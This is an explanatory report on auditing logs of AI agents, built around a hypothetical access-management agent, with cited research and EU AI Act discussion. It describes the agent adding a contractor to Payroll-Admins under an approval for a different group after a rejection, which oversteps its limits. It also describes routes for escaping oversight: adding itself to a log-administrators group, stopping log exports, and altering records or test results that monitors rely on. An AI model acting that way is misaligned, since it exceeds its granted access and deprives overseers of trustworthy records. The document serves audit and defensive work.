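Gemini's 85% is less impressive because it also suspected two in five clean records. Claude was the best reader overall and noticed about half of the alterations. Professional auditors might do better than the volunteers who took part, and newer models might also do better, at least with clumsy alterations. But even a better reader can't detect an alteration that leaves no trace. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether records from the aider test were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with an omitted reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, which is hardly a difference.

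The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages their answers relied on and mark the corroborated ones, and the share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An AI reader's claim that a log entry is supported is therefore a poor substitute for checking who wrote the supporting passage.

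Records can have gaps even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked calls the model had made, either for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected a call's argument. Those records contained no false entries and no sign that anything was missing. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. If access-helper's harness worked this way, an auditor might never learn that the agent had first tried to add Osei to three groups at once.

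Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they kept a ledger outside the harness. One part recorded all messages between the harness and the model, and another recorded the processes that started and the files that changed. Software compared the ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the record were fabrications or rewrites.

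Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules for the GPT-5.5 runs before any records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It did report gaps in some clean records, but only where SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls. In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because some harnesses never send a run's last tool output back to the model. With further exceptions, it flagged one clean record. A company that sets up such a comparison will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

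The ledger's position also matters. In another test, a modified harness changed a failing test result into a passing one before showing it to the model. The false result then entered both the record and the part of the ledger that contained messages. The other part of the ledger contained the test program's actual exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. None of the tasks involved administrative actions, but the same lesson applies to them, so the second writer should record changes where they take effect. A copy of the messages between access-helper and its model would show that the model had asked for a change, but not that the directory made it.

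### Why no seal proves completeness

Zhao and colleagues prove that the aider result is not specific to one test. Suppose two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other. By their Lemma 1, a sound method must call that claim undecidable. The reasoning is the same as for Park's confirmation. The method must return the same verdict for both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

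By Corollary 1, a sound method can never find a claim supported if a violating action could always have happened without changing the independent records. An example is the claim that every addition to Payroll-Admins in October had the owner's prior approval, when the auditor has only the harness's log. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, there could also have been an unapproved addition that the harness left out of its log. The records would be the same but the claim would be false, so Lemma 1 applies.

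Corollary 3 extends this to sealed logs. The imagined addition changes neither the signed entries nor any checkpoint of them, so signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't justify a verdict of "supported" under the same conditions. Without them, though, the auditor couldn't rely even on the entries she has.

The proofs assume that the harness may omit actions but never invents them. This assumption favors the sealed log, since Dai and colleagues showed how easily a harness can be made to invent things. The sealed log is still inadequate without the assumption, because dropping it only adds histories that fit the same records, and a sound method would have to be right in all of them. An auditor may still reasonably believe that a well-tested harness logs everything, but the evidence for that belief comes from the tests rather than the seal.

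Refuting the claim takes much less. One unapproved addition is enough, just as email tx-23 was enough to refute the firm's claim.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with the email agent and policy P-7. In State D, the agent's log has no grant for email tx-31 and no identifier to link it with other records. The authorization server's log for that hour would show whether a grant existed, but the firm lost that log when it moved its storage. Whether the email violated P-7 is therefore undecidable. The auditor should not report a violation, because the grant may have existed, but should report the lost log as a separate fault in record-keeping.

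In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. An auditor with only the agent's log would see three valid entries and have no reason to look for a fourth. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the fourth email. The auditor can't tell whether the agent broke P-7 until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

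State D has happened on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* describes a fault that began on 2 September 2024 in software that uploaded Microsoft's own log data. The fault left logs potentially incomplete for several weeks, including Entra sign-in and activity logs, and some of the lost data could not be recovered. A second writer's log is therefore not guaranteed to be complete, and the company needs some way to test it too.

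### The directory as second writer

Dai and colleagues had to build their second writer, but for access changes most companies already have one in the directory that holds group memberships. A change affects who can do what only if it reaches the directory. The directory's log can therefore serve as an independent record of what access-helper changed, provided that neither the agent nor the team that runs it controls that log. Kühlewind and Birkholz ask for the same arrangement in their proposed audit format, in which services record the requests they observe, whatever the agent reports, and a system separate from the agent stores the records.

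Existing products offer a good start. Microsoft's sample entry for "Add member to group" contains the initiator, the time, the result and a correlation identifier. Microsoft says that nobody can change or delete entries in Entra's audit log. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, its services always log changes to permissions, and customers can't turn this off. Most logs of who read data are off by default, so there may be no comparable record of what Osei looked at.

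Reconciliation means checking every entry in each log against the other. The table shows this for five hypothetical changes on the morning of 12 October.

| Change | Harness's log | Directory's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 09:14 | Added kosei to payroll-admins until 14 October, 17:00 | The same, by agent-access-helper | The logs agree |
| 2, at 09:31 | Added ademir to payroll-readers | Added ademir to payroll-editors, by agent-access-helper | Wrong group in one log |
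| 3, at 10:05 | Added scole to payroll-users | No entry | No sign that the change happened |
| 4, at 10:40 | No entry | Added jvos to payroll-admins, by agent-access-helper | Missing from the harness's log |
| 5, at 11:15 | No entry | Added tkaya to payroll-admins, by svc-directory | Actor unknown |

The auditor first looks in the directory's log for a counterpart to each entry in the harness's log. This confirms change 1 and exposes the problems with changes 2 and 3. For change 2, she should rely on the directory's log, because the directory made the change, and she can check the current members of both groups. The call for change 3 may have failed before it reached the directory, in which case the harness logged only the intention. If Cole isn't in the group and the directory has no record of his removal, the harness's entry is probably false.

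She then starts from the directory's log and looks for each change in the harness's log. Only checking in this direction reveals changes 4 and 5. Change 4 is the serious one because it made someone a payroll administrator, and the harness's log would have passed verification without it even if the log were signed and hash-chained. The agent may have used a tool that bypasses the harness's logging, or someone may have stolen the agent's credentials.

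The comparison also lets the auditor calculate coverage. The directory attributes three changes to access-helper, and the harness's log has entries for two of them, so coverage is 67%. If access-helper also made change 5, coverage is 50%.

Both logs need a shared request identifier for this to work well, because timestamps alone may be ambiguous if the agent makes several changes in a second. Software must also compare the parameters that determine each change's effect, or change 2 would count as a match. The second direction is harder because the company has to pick out the agent's changes from everyone else's. In Entra, Microsoft's `agentType` property should help.

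Software should find the mismatches for people to investigate. When Dai and colleagues simply gave their AI readers the ledger along with the record, how often the readers correctly named the fault in a run barely changed on the first set of runs. This is only indirect evidence, because the readers weren't asked to use the ledger to look for alterations.

The company should also test the directory's own log against saved membership lists. If it starts with the Payroll-Admins list saved on 1 October and applies every logged addition and removal, the result should match the list saved on 31 October. An extra name means the log lacks a change. The test misses anyone who joined and left between the two dates, such as Osei with his two-day membership, so the company should save the list at least daily for a sensitive group.

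Even when an entry matches the directory perfectly, the directory can confirm who joined which group and when, but usually not what Dana Ruiz wanted or why the agent chose that group. An agent's own account of its work is often inaccurate. The authorization server is the second writer for Park's approval. Zhao and colleagues recommend that organisations name a second writer for every class of consequential action, and one access change may have two or three.

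### Log administrators and shared accounts

If access-helper can administer the directory's log, that log is no longer an independent record. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces NIST's warning that privileged users who are under audit may block logging or modify records. NIST's control lets only a defined subset of privileged users manage the log.

An agent that manages groups can get around this rule without touching the log. If the company gives control of the log to a group called Log-Admins, and access-helper may edit any group, access-helper can add its own account to Log-Admins. The company should therefore set the directory to refuse any change the agent tries to make to that group or to any group nested inside it. Just logging the change would be of little use if the agent's next step were to switch off the log.

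A vendor's protections for a log may not cover exported copies. Customers can't edit Entra's log, but many companies export it to their own storage, where their administrators may be able to change or delete files. An agent with access to that storage could alter the copy, or stop the export and leave a gap. Checkpoints held by an outside auditor protect the entries already exported. Detecting a stopped export requires an alarm that doesn't run under the agent's account.

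If Priya Nair maintains access-helper and also runs the directory, she can change both logs, even though different programs write them. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle operators who collude across all roles, or a service that refuses to record what happened. Dai and colleagues found one useful safeguard against a dishonest operator in the model supplier's records. The supplier had stored its own copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to the entry in the ledger. If an outside vendor hosts the directory, the directory's log can provide a similar check.

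Change 5 shows a different failure, caused by a shared account. The directory recorded the addition correctly, but under svc-directory, which people and programs share. The harness's log has no matching entry, which would be normal if a person made the change but alarming if the agent did. As in State E, the two logs together show that the addition happened but not who made it. The auditor can't count it for or against access-helper, but she can still find that tkaya joined Payroll-Admins without a grant if the authorization server's log is complete and the rule applies to everyone.

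### Retention and privacy

Reconciliation works only while both logs exist. Microsoft keeps Entra's audit log for seven days in the free edition and 30 days in the two main paid ones, unless the customer exports it. Osei's membership began on 12 October, so in a paid edition the directory's entry would be gone by mid-November. An auditor who arrived in December would have nothing to compare the harness's log with. Upgrading from the free edition at that point wouldn't bring the entry back. The simplest solution is to reconcile the logs every day and keep the results with the exported entries.

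The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate, as far as they control them, for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection rules, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). If access-helper were a high-risk system, the company could meet this requirement by keeping the agent's log for six months and still lose the directory's log, which is the more trustworthy record, after 30 days.

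Data protection law may require the company to correct or erase personal data, which is awkward with a hash chain. If Ines Duarte has a valid claim to have her name removed, deleting row 2 of the three-row log breaks the chain exactly as tampering would. A company's internal log isn't necessarily a blockchain, but blockchains have the same problem because they also link their entries by hashes. The board of EU data protection regulators (EDPB) published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026. According to PPC Land, the general rule is to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles.

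One solution is to keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain, an option that Kühlewind and Birkholz want future standards to allow. Row 2 would then contain a hash in place of `iduarte`, and the company could delete the name from the store without breaking the chain's verification. Because someone could recover a short account name by hashing every employee's name and comparing the results, the company should add a secret random value before hashing and delete that value along with the name. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that even then, registering a hash with an outside service reveals that something happened at that time.

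After the name is deleted, the auditor can confirm that somebody left Payroll-Users on 15 October, but not who. The auditor then can't check any rule that depends on the person's identity, unless another record still has the name. The company should decide in advance how long its audits need names and delete everyone's after that period, so that auditors can find the reason for a missing name in the retention policy.

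The identifiers that allow reconciliation also create a privacy risk. If the same task identifier appears in the ticket system, the authorization server, the directory and the payroll system, anyone who can read all four logs can follow Ruiz's work across them. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only particular auditors can read it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For the payroll rule, these are the account, the group, the end date, the time, the actor and the request identifier. The directory doesn't need a copy of Ruiz's message or the 14 rejected bank details.

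## Using the log to hold someone accountable for an access change

Suppose the company in the payroll example advertises its agent this way: "A person approves every access change our AI agent makes." In December 2026 an auditor has to find out whether this was true in the last financial quarter (1 September to 30 November). If it wasn't, the company also wants to know who should be held accountable.

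### Fixing the claim

Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor settle what the advertisement means before she opens the log. Under their Definition 1, a claim about an AI agent is auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records (which must be obtainable from named writers), and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The advertisement is not auditable either, so the auditor and the company agree on a replacement.

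| Element | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy 27, version 4: a contractor may join Payroll-Admins only under a grant that names the account, the group and the end time. The payroll system's owner or a registered deputy must approve the grant before the change. |
| Actions and period | Every addition of a contractor to Payroll-Admins by access-helper from 1 September to 30 November 2026 |
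| Records and writers | The directory's log (exported by the directory team), the authorization server's grant log (exported by the identity team), the register of system owners and deputies (kept by the internal controls department), and the harness's log (supplied by the team that maintains the agent) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if any addition violated the policy. Supported if the records cover every addition and all of them complied. Otherwise undecidable. |

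The new claim is much narrower than the advertisement because it leaves out employees, removals and every other group. On 18 October, access-helper gave the engineer Mara Lind emergency access that nobody had approved beforehand. The new claim doesn't cover her because she isn't a contractor, though a customer who read the advertisement would probably expect it to. The audit report should print both sentences so that the company can't use a favourable verdict on the narrow claim to defend the broad one.

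Agreeing on the claim first also stops either side from adjusting it to fit the results. Otherwise, once an awkward addition turned up, the company could argue that "contractor" was never meant to include people hired through an agency. The version number matters for the same reason. If the company had tightened policy 27 in October, the auditor would have to judge September's additions by the older text.

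Zhao and colleagues have not tested this method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" when that is correct.

### Obtaining every addition

The company first offers a screenshot of access-helper's settings showing that the approval step was on, but this can't settle the claim. In State A of their email case, Zhao and colleagues give the auditor only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The auditor can't decide the claim about March because a configuration contains no record of any email. The screenshot likewise shows what should have happened to a request but contains no record of the quarter's additions.

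The auditor takes her list from the directory's log, since the harness's log might be missing some changes. She searches for the operation `group.member.add`, the group `payroll-admins`, the agent's account and the type "contractor", and finds 40 additions. The harness's log contains the same 40. She also checks that no group was nested inside Payroll-Admins and that no shared account added a contractor during the quarter, because either could have hidden an addition by the agent.

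She needs the structured records for this, because a text search for "Payroll-Admins" would also return removals and refused attempts.

### Testing the entries

Software compares each addition with its grant. It checks that the account, group and end time match, that the approval came before the addition, and that the approver was on the register that day. Thirty-eight additions pass and two fail. The table shows both failures and two of the passes.

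| Contractor | Change in the directory's log | Grant in the authorization server's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi Osei | 12 October, 09:14: Payroll-Admins until 14 October, 17:00 | g-7702, approved by Lena Park at 09:02, same group and end time | complied |
| Ana Petrov | 27 October, 13:20: Payroll-Admins until 30 October, 17:00 | g-7745, approved by Lena Park at 13:05, same group and end time | complied |
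| Nadia Brandt | 5 November, 10:44: Payroll-Admins until 12 November, 17:00 | g-7790, approved by Lena Park at 10:12, for Payroll-Editors | violated |
| Samir Haddad | 17 November, 15:30: Payroll-Admins until 19 November, 17:00 | g-7833, approved by Hugo Lindqvist at 15:02, same group and end time | undecidable |

Nadia Brandt's plain-language entry looks just as good as Osei's:

> 5 November 2026, 10:44 UTC: The agent access-helper added the contractor Nadia Brandt (nbrandt) to the group Payroll-Admins until 12 November 2026, 17:00 UTC. It acted on behalf of Dana Ruiz (druiz). Lena Park (lpark), the payroll system owner, approved the change at 10:12 UTC (grant g-7790).

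An auditor who read all 40 entries carefully would have passed this one. The harness had stored Park's name and the grant number, and the template turned them into "approved the change" regardless of which group the grant covered. The auditor could find the violation only by comparing the two group fields.

Before reporting it, the auditor has to rule out a second grant that covered Payroll-Admins. Under Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 1, a single uncovered action is enough for her to find the claim contradicted, but only if the grant log is complete for the relevant period, which begins before the change. If the company's grants lapse after 30 days, she needs every grant from 6 October onwards. The authorization server numbers its grants in sequence, no number is missing, and none of the grants covers adding Brandt to Payroll-Admins.

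With Samir Haddad the plain sentence saves her time. It ends:

> Hugo Lindqvist (hlindqvist) approved the change at 15:02 UTC (grant g-7833). Authority: none recorded.

She sees immediately what to ask, and Lindqvist, a payroll manager, tells her that he was standing in for Park that week. Park agrees. But the internal controls department keeps its list of deputies in a spreadsheet that it overwrites every Monday, and no copy from the week of 16 November survives. They may well be right, but the agreed decision rule depends on the register, so she reports the addition as undecidable, names the missing list, and mentions their statements separately. She also reports the overwriting as a separate fault, since it will cause the same problem whenever a deputy approves something.

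Ana Petrov's addition complied with policy 27, and no software check would have singled it out. The auditor noticed it only because she was reading a sample of ten entries in full, and this one gave the purpose from the ticket, "To check one payslip." Petrov could have done that as a member of Payroll-Readers. Policy 27 doesn't forbid giving people more access than they need, so this is an observation for Park, not a violation. A person can spot this kind of problem within seconds in a readable sentence but might easily miss it in forty lines of JSON.

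Sampling would have been a poor way to test the policy itself. A random sample of ten of the 40 additions has a 75% chance of missing Brandt. A clean sample can't support a claim about all 40, because the violation may be among the 30 that nobody tested. Software can compare all 40 in moments, so the auditor needs a sample only for questions that require a person, such as whether the ticket justified the access.

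Her report can be short:

> The claim is contradicted. From 1 September to 30 November 2026, access-helper added contractors to Payroll-Admins 40 times. Thirty-eight of these additions met policy 27, version 4. One violated it because the agent added Nadia Brandt to Payroll-Admins on 5 November under an approval for Payroll-Editors. One can't be judged because the list that would show whether Hugo Lindqvist was allowed to approve Samir Haddad's access on 17 November no longer exists.

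One error in 40 is enough to contradict the company's claim because it said "every" addition met the policy. The same records would have supported a claim that at least 90% did. Even without Brandt's case, the original claim would have been unsupported because of Haddad's.

### How SOC 2 and financial audits differ

Much of this procedure comes from established auditing. Zhao and colleagues adapted Definition 1 from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, in which an independent practitioner examines and reports on someone's claim. Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether she can obtain the evidence. Another international standard, ISA 315, distinguishes completeness from occurrence, which means that recorded events happened. The auditor tested the completeness of the harness's log by comparing it with the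 directory's.

SOC 2 examinations routinely cover access changes. In these examinations, accountants report on a service company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which include authorising users before giving them access. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, so a screenshot of the approval setting would be reasonable evidence. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, so the accountants must examine actual changes. They usually test a sample, because each test traditionally meant finding a form or an email by hand.

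An auditor of financial statements would care about the same access change because somebody with too much access to payroll could create false payments, which might make the accounts materially wrong. She would treat Brandt's addition as a control failure, then check what Brandt did between 5 and 12 November and whether another control, such as a monthly comparison of payments with contracts, would have caught a false payment. If she was satisfied on both points, she could still issue a clean opinion on the accounts.

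These audits therefore tolerate some exceptions, while a claim about "every" change doesn't. They also differ in how they treat missing evidence. Where the payroll audit reports "undecidable", a SOC 2 auditor who asked for proof of Lindqvist's authority and received none would probably record an exception, even if Haddad's access was proper, because the company has to show that the control worked. Both approaches are defensible. But a company that can turn a violation into an "undecidable" by losing a list has little reason to keep the list, so the audit report should make the missing record as prominent as the violation.

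### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has logging and oversight duties for high-risk AI systems, but none of them applies yet. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, to monitor it after release, and to help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

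Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The article lists no fields for an agent that edits group memberships, so the company couldn't use it to decide whether a log needs the end date of a membership or the name of the approver.

Article 14 covers human oversight and requires, among other things, that overseers can understand the system's limitations. According to the European Commission, Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these organisations have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers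 must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Article 26 also requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company that regularly replaces the model behind its agent could lose the exemption.

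Many administrative agents may fall outside these duties. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification largely on the provider's intended purpose for the system. Changing group memberships on request doesn't obviously match any use in Annex III. Even for critical infrastructure, the draft excludes systems intended exclusively for cybersecurity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

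But an agent's description can bring it within the rules. If a vendor presents access-helper as an assistant for any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The company using the agent could also become a provider by giving it a new purpose. If the company told access-helper to screen job applicants as well as create their accounts, it would probably have a high-risk system and a provider's duties.

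### The unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to supply some of the detail missing from Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is an international standard that provides common requirements and an information model for logging events. CEN's draft European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and links it to the AI Act.

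Neither standard was finished when Zhao and colleagues checked in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, was "under approval" after going out for public comment on 28 May. The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, decided to skip the formal vote on such drafts if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version.

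After a harmonised standard is published, the EU's Official Journal still has to cite it before companies that follow it can be presumed to comply with the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission has to review the text before the journal cites it.

The European draft describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. This test covers the product's behavior, so the company could show that the released version of access-helper was running and editing groups as intended, and still not know whether Park had approved Brandt's membership.

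Some details of the draft would help with accountability, though. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a company could log "approval expected, none received" as a separate entry. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take far longer than six months. The draft also uses an older ISO definition of "integrity" that includes accuracy and completeness, so a vendor who claims "integrity" under the standard promises that entries are accurate and complete as well as unaltered.

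### From a violation to a responsible person

The audit has established that Brandt's addition broke policy 27. It hasn't established whose fault that was. To hold a particular person accountable, the company needs five premises:

1. The change broke a rule that was in force.
2. The person had a duty at the time that was meant to prevent such a violation.
3. The person had the knowledge, authority and means to fulfil the duty.
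4. The person didn't fulfil it.
5. If the person had fulfilled it, the violation probably wouldn't have happened.

The logs prove the first premise. For the others, the auditor starts by using the records' shared task identifier to reconstruct the sequence of events. Dana Ruiz asked in a ticket for Brandt to be able to edit bank details. Park approved membership in Payroll-Editors, which allows exactly that. At 10:41 the directory rejected Brandt's addition because the group had reached its limit of 20 members. Three minutes later access-helper added her to Payroll-Admins instead, citing the same grant. The directory accepted the change because it checked only that the grant existed, not which group it covered.

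| Person | What the records show | Where the argument stands |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz | She asked for edit access only | Premise 4 fails |
| Lena Park | She approved the right group | Premise 4 fails |
| Priya Nair, who maintains access-helper | The agent's account could edit any payroll group | Premises 2 and 3 need evidence |
| Ewa Malik, who runs the directory | The directory didn't compare grants with changes | Premises 2 and 3 need evidence |

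The log has already been useful in clearing Ruiz and Park, whose names appear in the entry. Access-helper made the change but isn't in the table. The company can correct the agent or switch it off, but a person has to decide to do that and answer for not having done it sooner.

To choose between Nair and Malik, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log, in this case a list of controls, an email and perhaps a budget meeting. Suppose the company's list of controls makes Malik responsible for ensuring that the directory enforces grants, and that Nair asked her on 14 September to add a comparison of groups, but Malik postponed it until January. All five premises then seem to hold for Malik. But if Malik's manager had refused her the staff for the work, premise 3 would be doubtful and the responsibility would move up to the manager. Nair may also be partly responsible, since she might have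 been able to limit the agent's permissions herself while she waited.

Nian and colleagues want an auditor to be able to recover the responsibility chain behind a violation from the log alone. For Brandt's addition, that chain would include Ruiz and Park, who did their jobs properly, and Malik would appear only through the system she runs. A company that held everyone in the chain responsible would punish the wrong people. Zhao and colleagues more cautiously state that a verdict about a policy does not by itself decide liability.

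The second premise is the easiest to establish in advance. The company can list who must ensure that changes to each sensitive group match their approvals. It can keep old versions of this list and record the version number in the log entry. Otherwise the people involved will argue after the incident about whose job it was. Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations contribute to an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure an agent is reliable alone. If a vendor had supplied access-helper, the company would also need to check the contract to find out whether the vendor or Nair was supposed to limit the agent's permissions.

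### Blocking instead of recording

Nian and colleagues agree that blocking bad actions matters a great deal, but they argue that a company also needs a log. They say that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action still needs a trace, and someone has to be able to find out who overrode a block. This is their reply to the objection that a company should spend its money on blocking bad actions instead of describing them afterwards, since nobody would need to assign blame for Brandt's access if the directory had refused the change.

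They also argue that checking an action before it happens doesn't compete with recording it, because one program can do both at the same time. Their evidence comes from Aegis, a tool they developed. It examines each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. By comparison, a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median, 10,000 access changes a year would delay the company by about 83 seconds.

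The figure counters the complaint that recording slows agents down, but it excludes the time a person takes to decide on the calls Aegis sends them and the resources needed to keep and audit the records. Approvals and audits would require most of that time and those resources with or without such a tool.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set the researchers built, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Those calls were things like database queries and file reads, so the rate for access changes may differ. At the same rate, Aegis would wrongly stop about 120 of the company's 10,000 changes each year. A person who has to override that many harmless blocks may also let a harmful change through, and an auditor could find that change only from a record.

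The objection is right that, for sensitive groups, the company should make the directory compare grants with changes before it spends anything on better-worded log entries. But a block can enforce only the rules that somebody has written. Petrov's unnecessary administrator access met every condition of policy 27, and a person discovered it by reading the log entry.

### The volume of entries

Another objection is that nobody can read everything agents do. If access-helper makes 2,500 changes in a quarter and an auditor spends 30 seconds on each entry, she needs about 21 hours, which is tedious but possible. Fifty such agents would take her more than a thousand hours, which no company will pay for.

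In the payroll audit, however, software did most of the reading. It narrowed the log first to 40 additions, then to two exceptions that a person needed to review. With more changes, the software's comparisons would take longer, but the auditor's work would grow only with the number of exceptions.

Missing fields can make that number very large. Suppose 5% of the 2,500 entries lack a field that a rule depends on, such as an end date, and the auditor needs 20 minutes to look for each one elsewhere. That comes to 125 cases and about 42 hours, twice as long as reading every entry would take. A company worried about volume should therefore start by making sure its fields are complete.

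The objection keeps some force for problems that no rule covers. The auditor has to read entries to find these, but a modest sample of plain-language entries is likely to reveal a common problem. If a problem affects 5% of the quarter's 2,500 changes, 60 entries chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it affects a single change, the chance is only 2.4%. The company therefore has to rely on rules and blocks to catch single serious mistakes, and some will still get through.

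### The approver as a moral crumple zone

The last objection is that when something goes wrong, the company may blame Lena Park for what a complicated system did. Her name is in 39 of the quarter's 40 approvals, and the log's plain sentences make it easy to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if she had little control over what happened.

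Brandt's entry shows how a log can contribute to this. It records that Park approved the change, and a manager who read only that sentence would conclude that she had let a contractor become a payroll administrator, when she had approved something more limited. If Park had been shown the right group but had to decide on 200 requests that morning, the sentence would be true but still unfair to her, because people who face too many prompts stop reading them.

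Leaving approvers' names out of the log would make matters worse, because without the grant in her name, Park couldn't have proved that she approved Payroll-Editors. A better safeguard is to apply the third premise strictly. Before the company holds an approver responsible, it should have to show that she saw the parameters that determined the change's effect, had enough time to consider them, and could refuse without being overruled. Article 26 similarly requires that overseers have authority and support as well as training. The company could adopt that standard for Park whether or not access-helper is legally high-risk.

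The log can also make the rest of the system as visible as the approver. The entry for a sensitive change could include which checks ran and what they compared, so that a reader doesn't take the person's approval for the only safeguard. The end of Brandt's entry would then read:

> Lena Park (lpark) had approved membership in Payroll-Editors, not Payroll-Admins (grant g-7790). The directory checked that the grant existed but not which group it covered.
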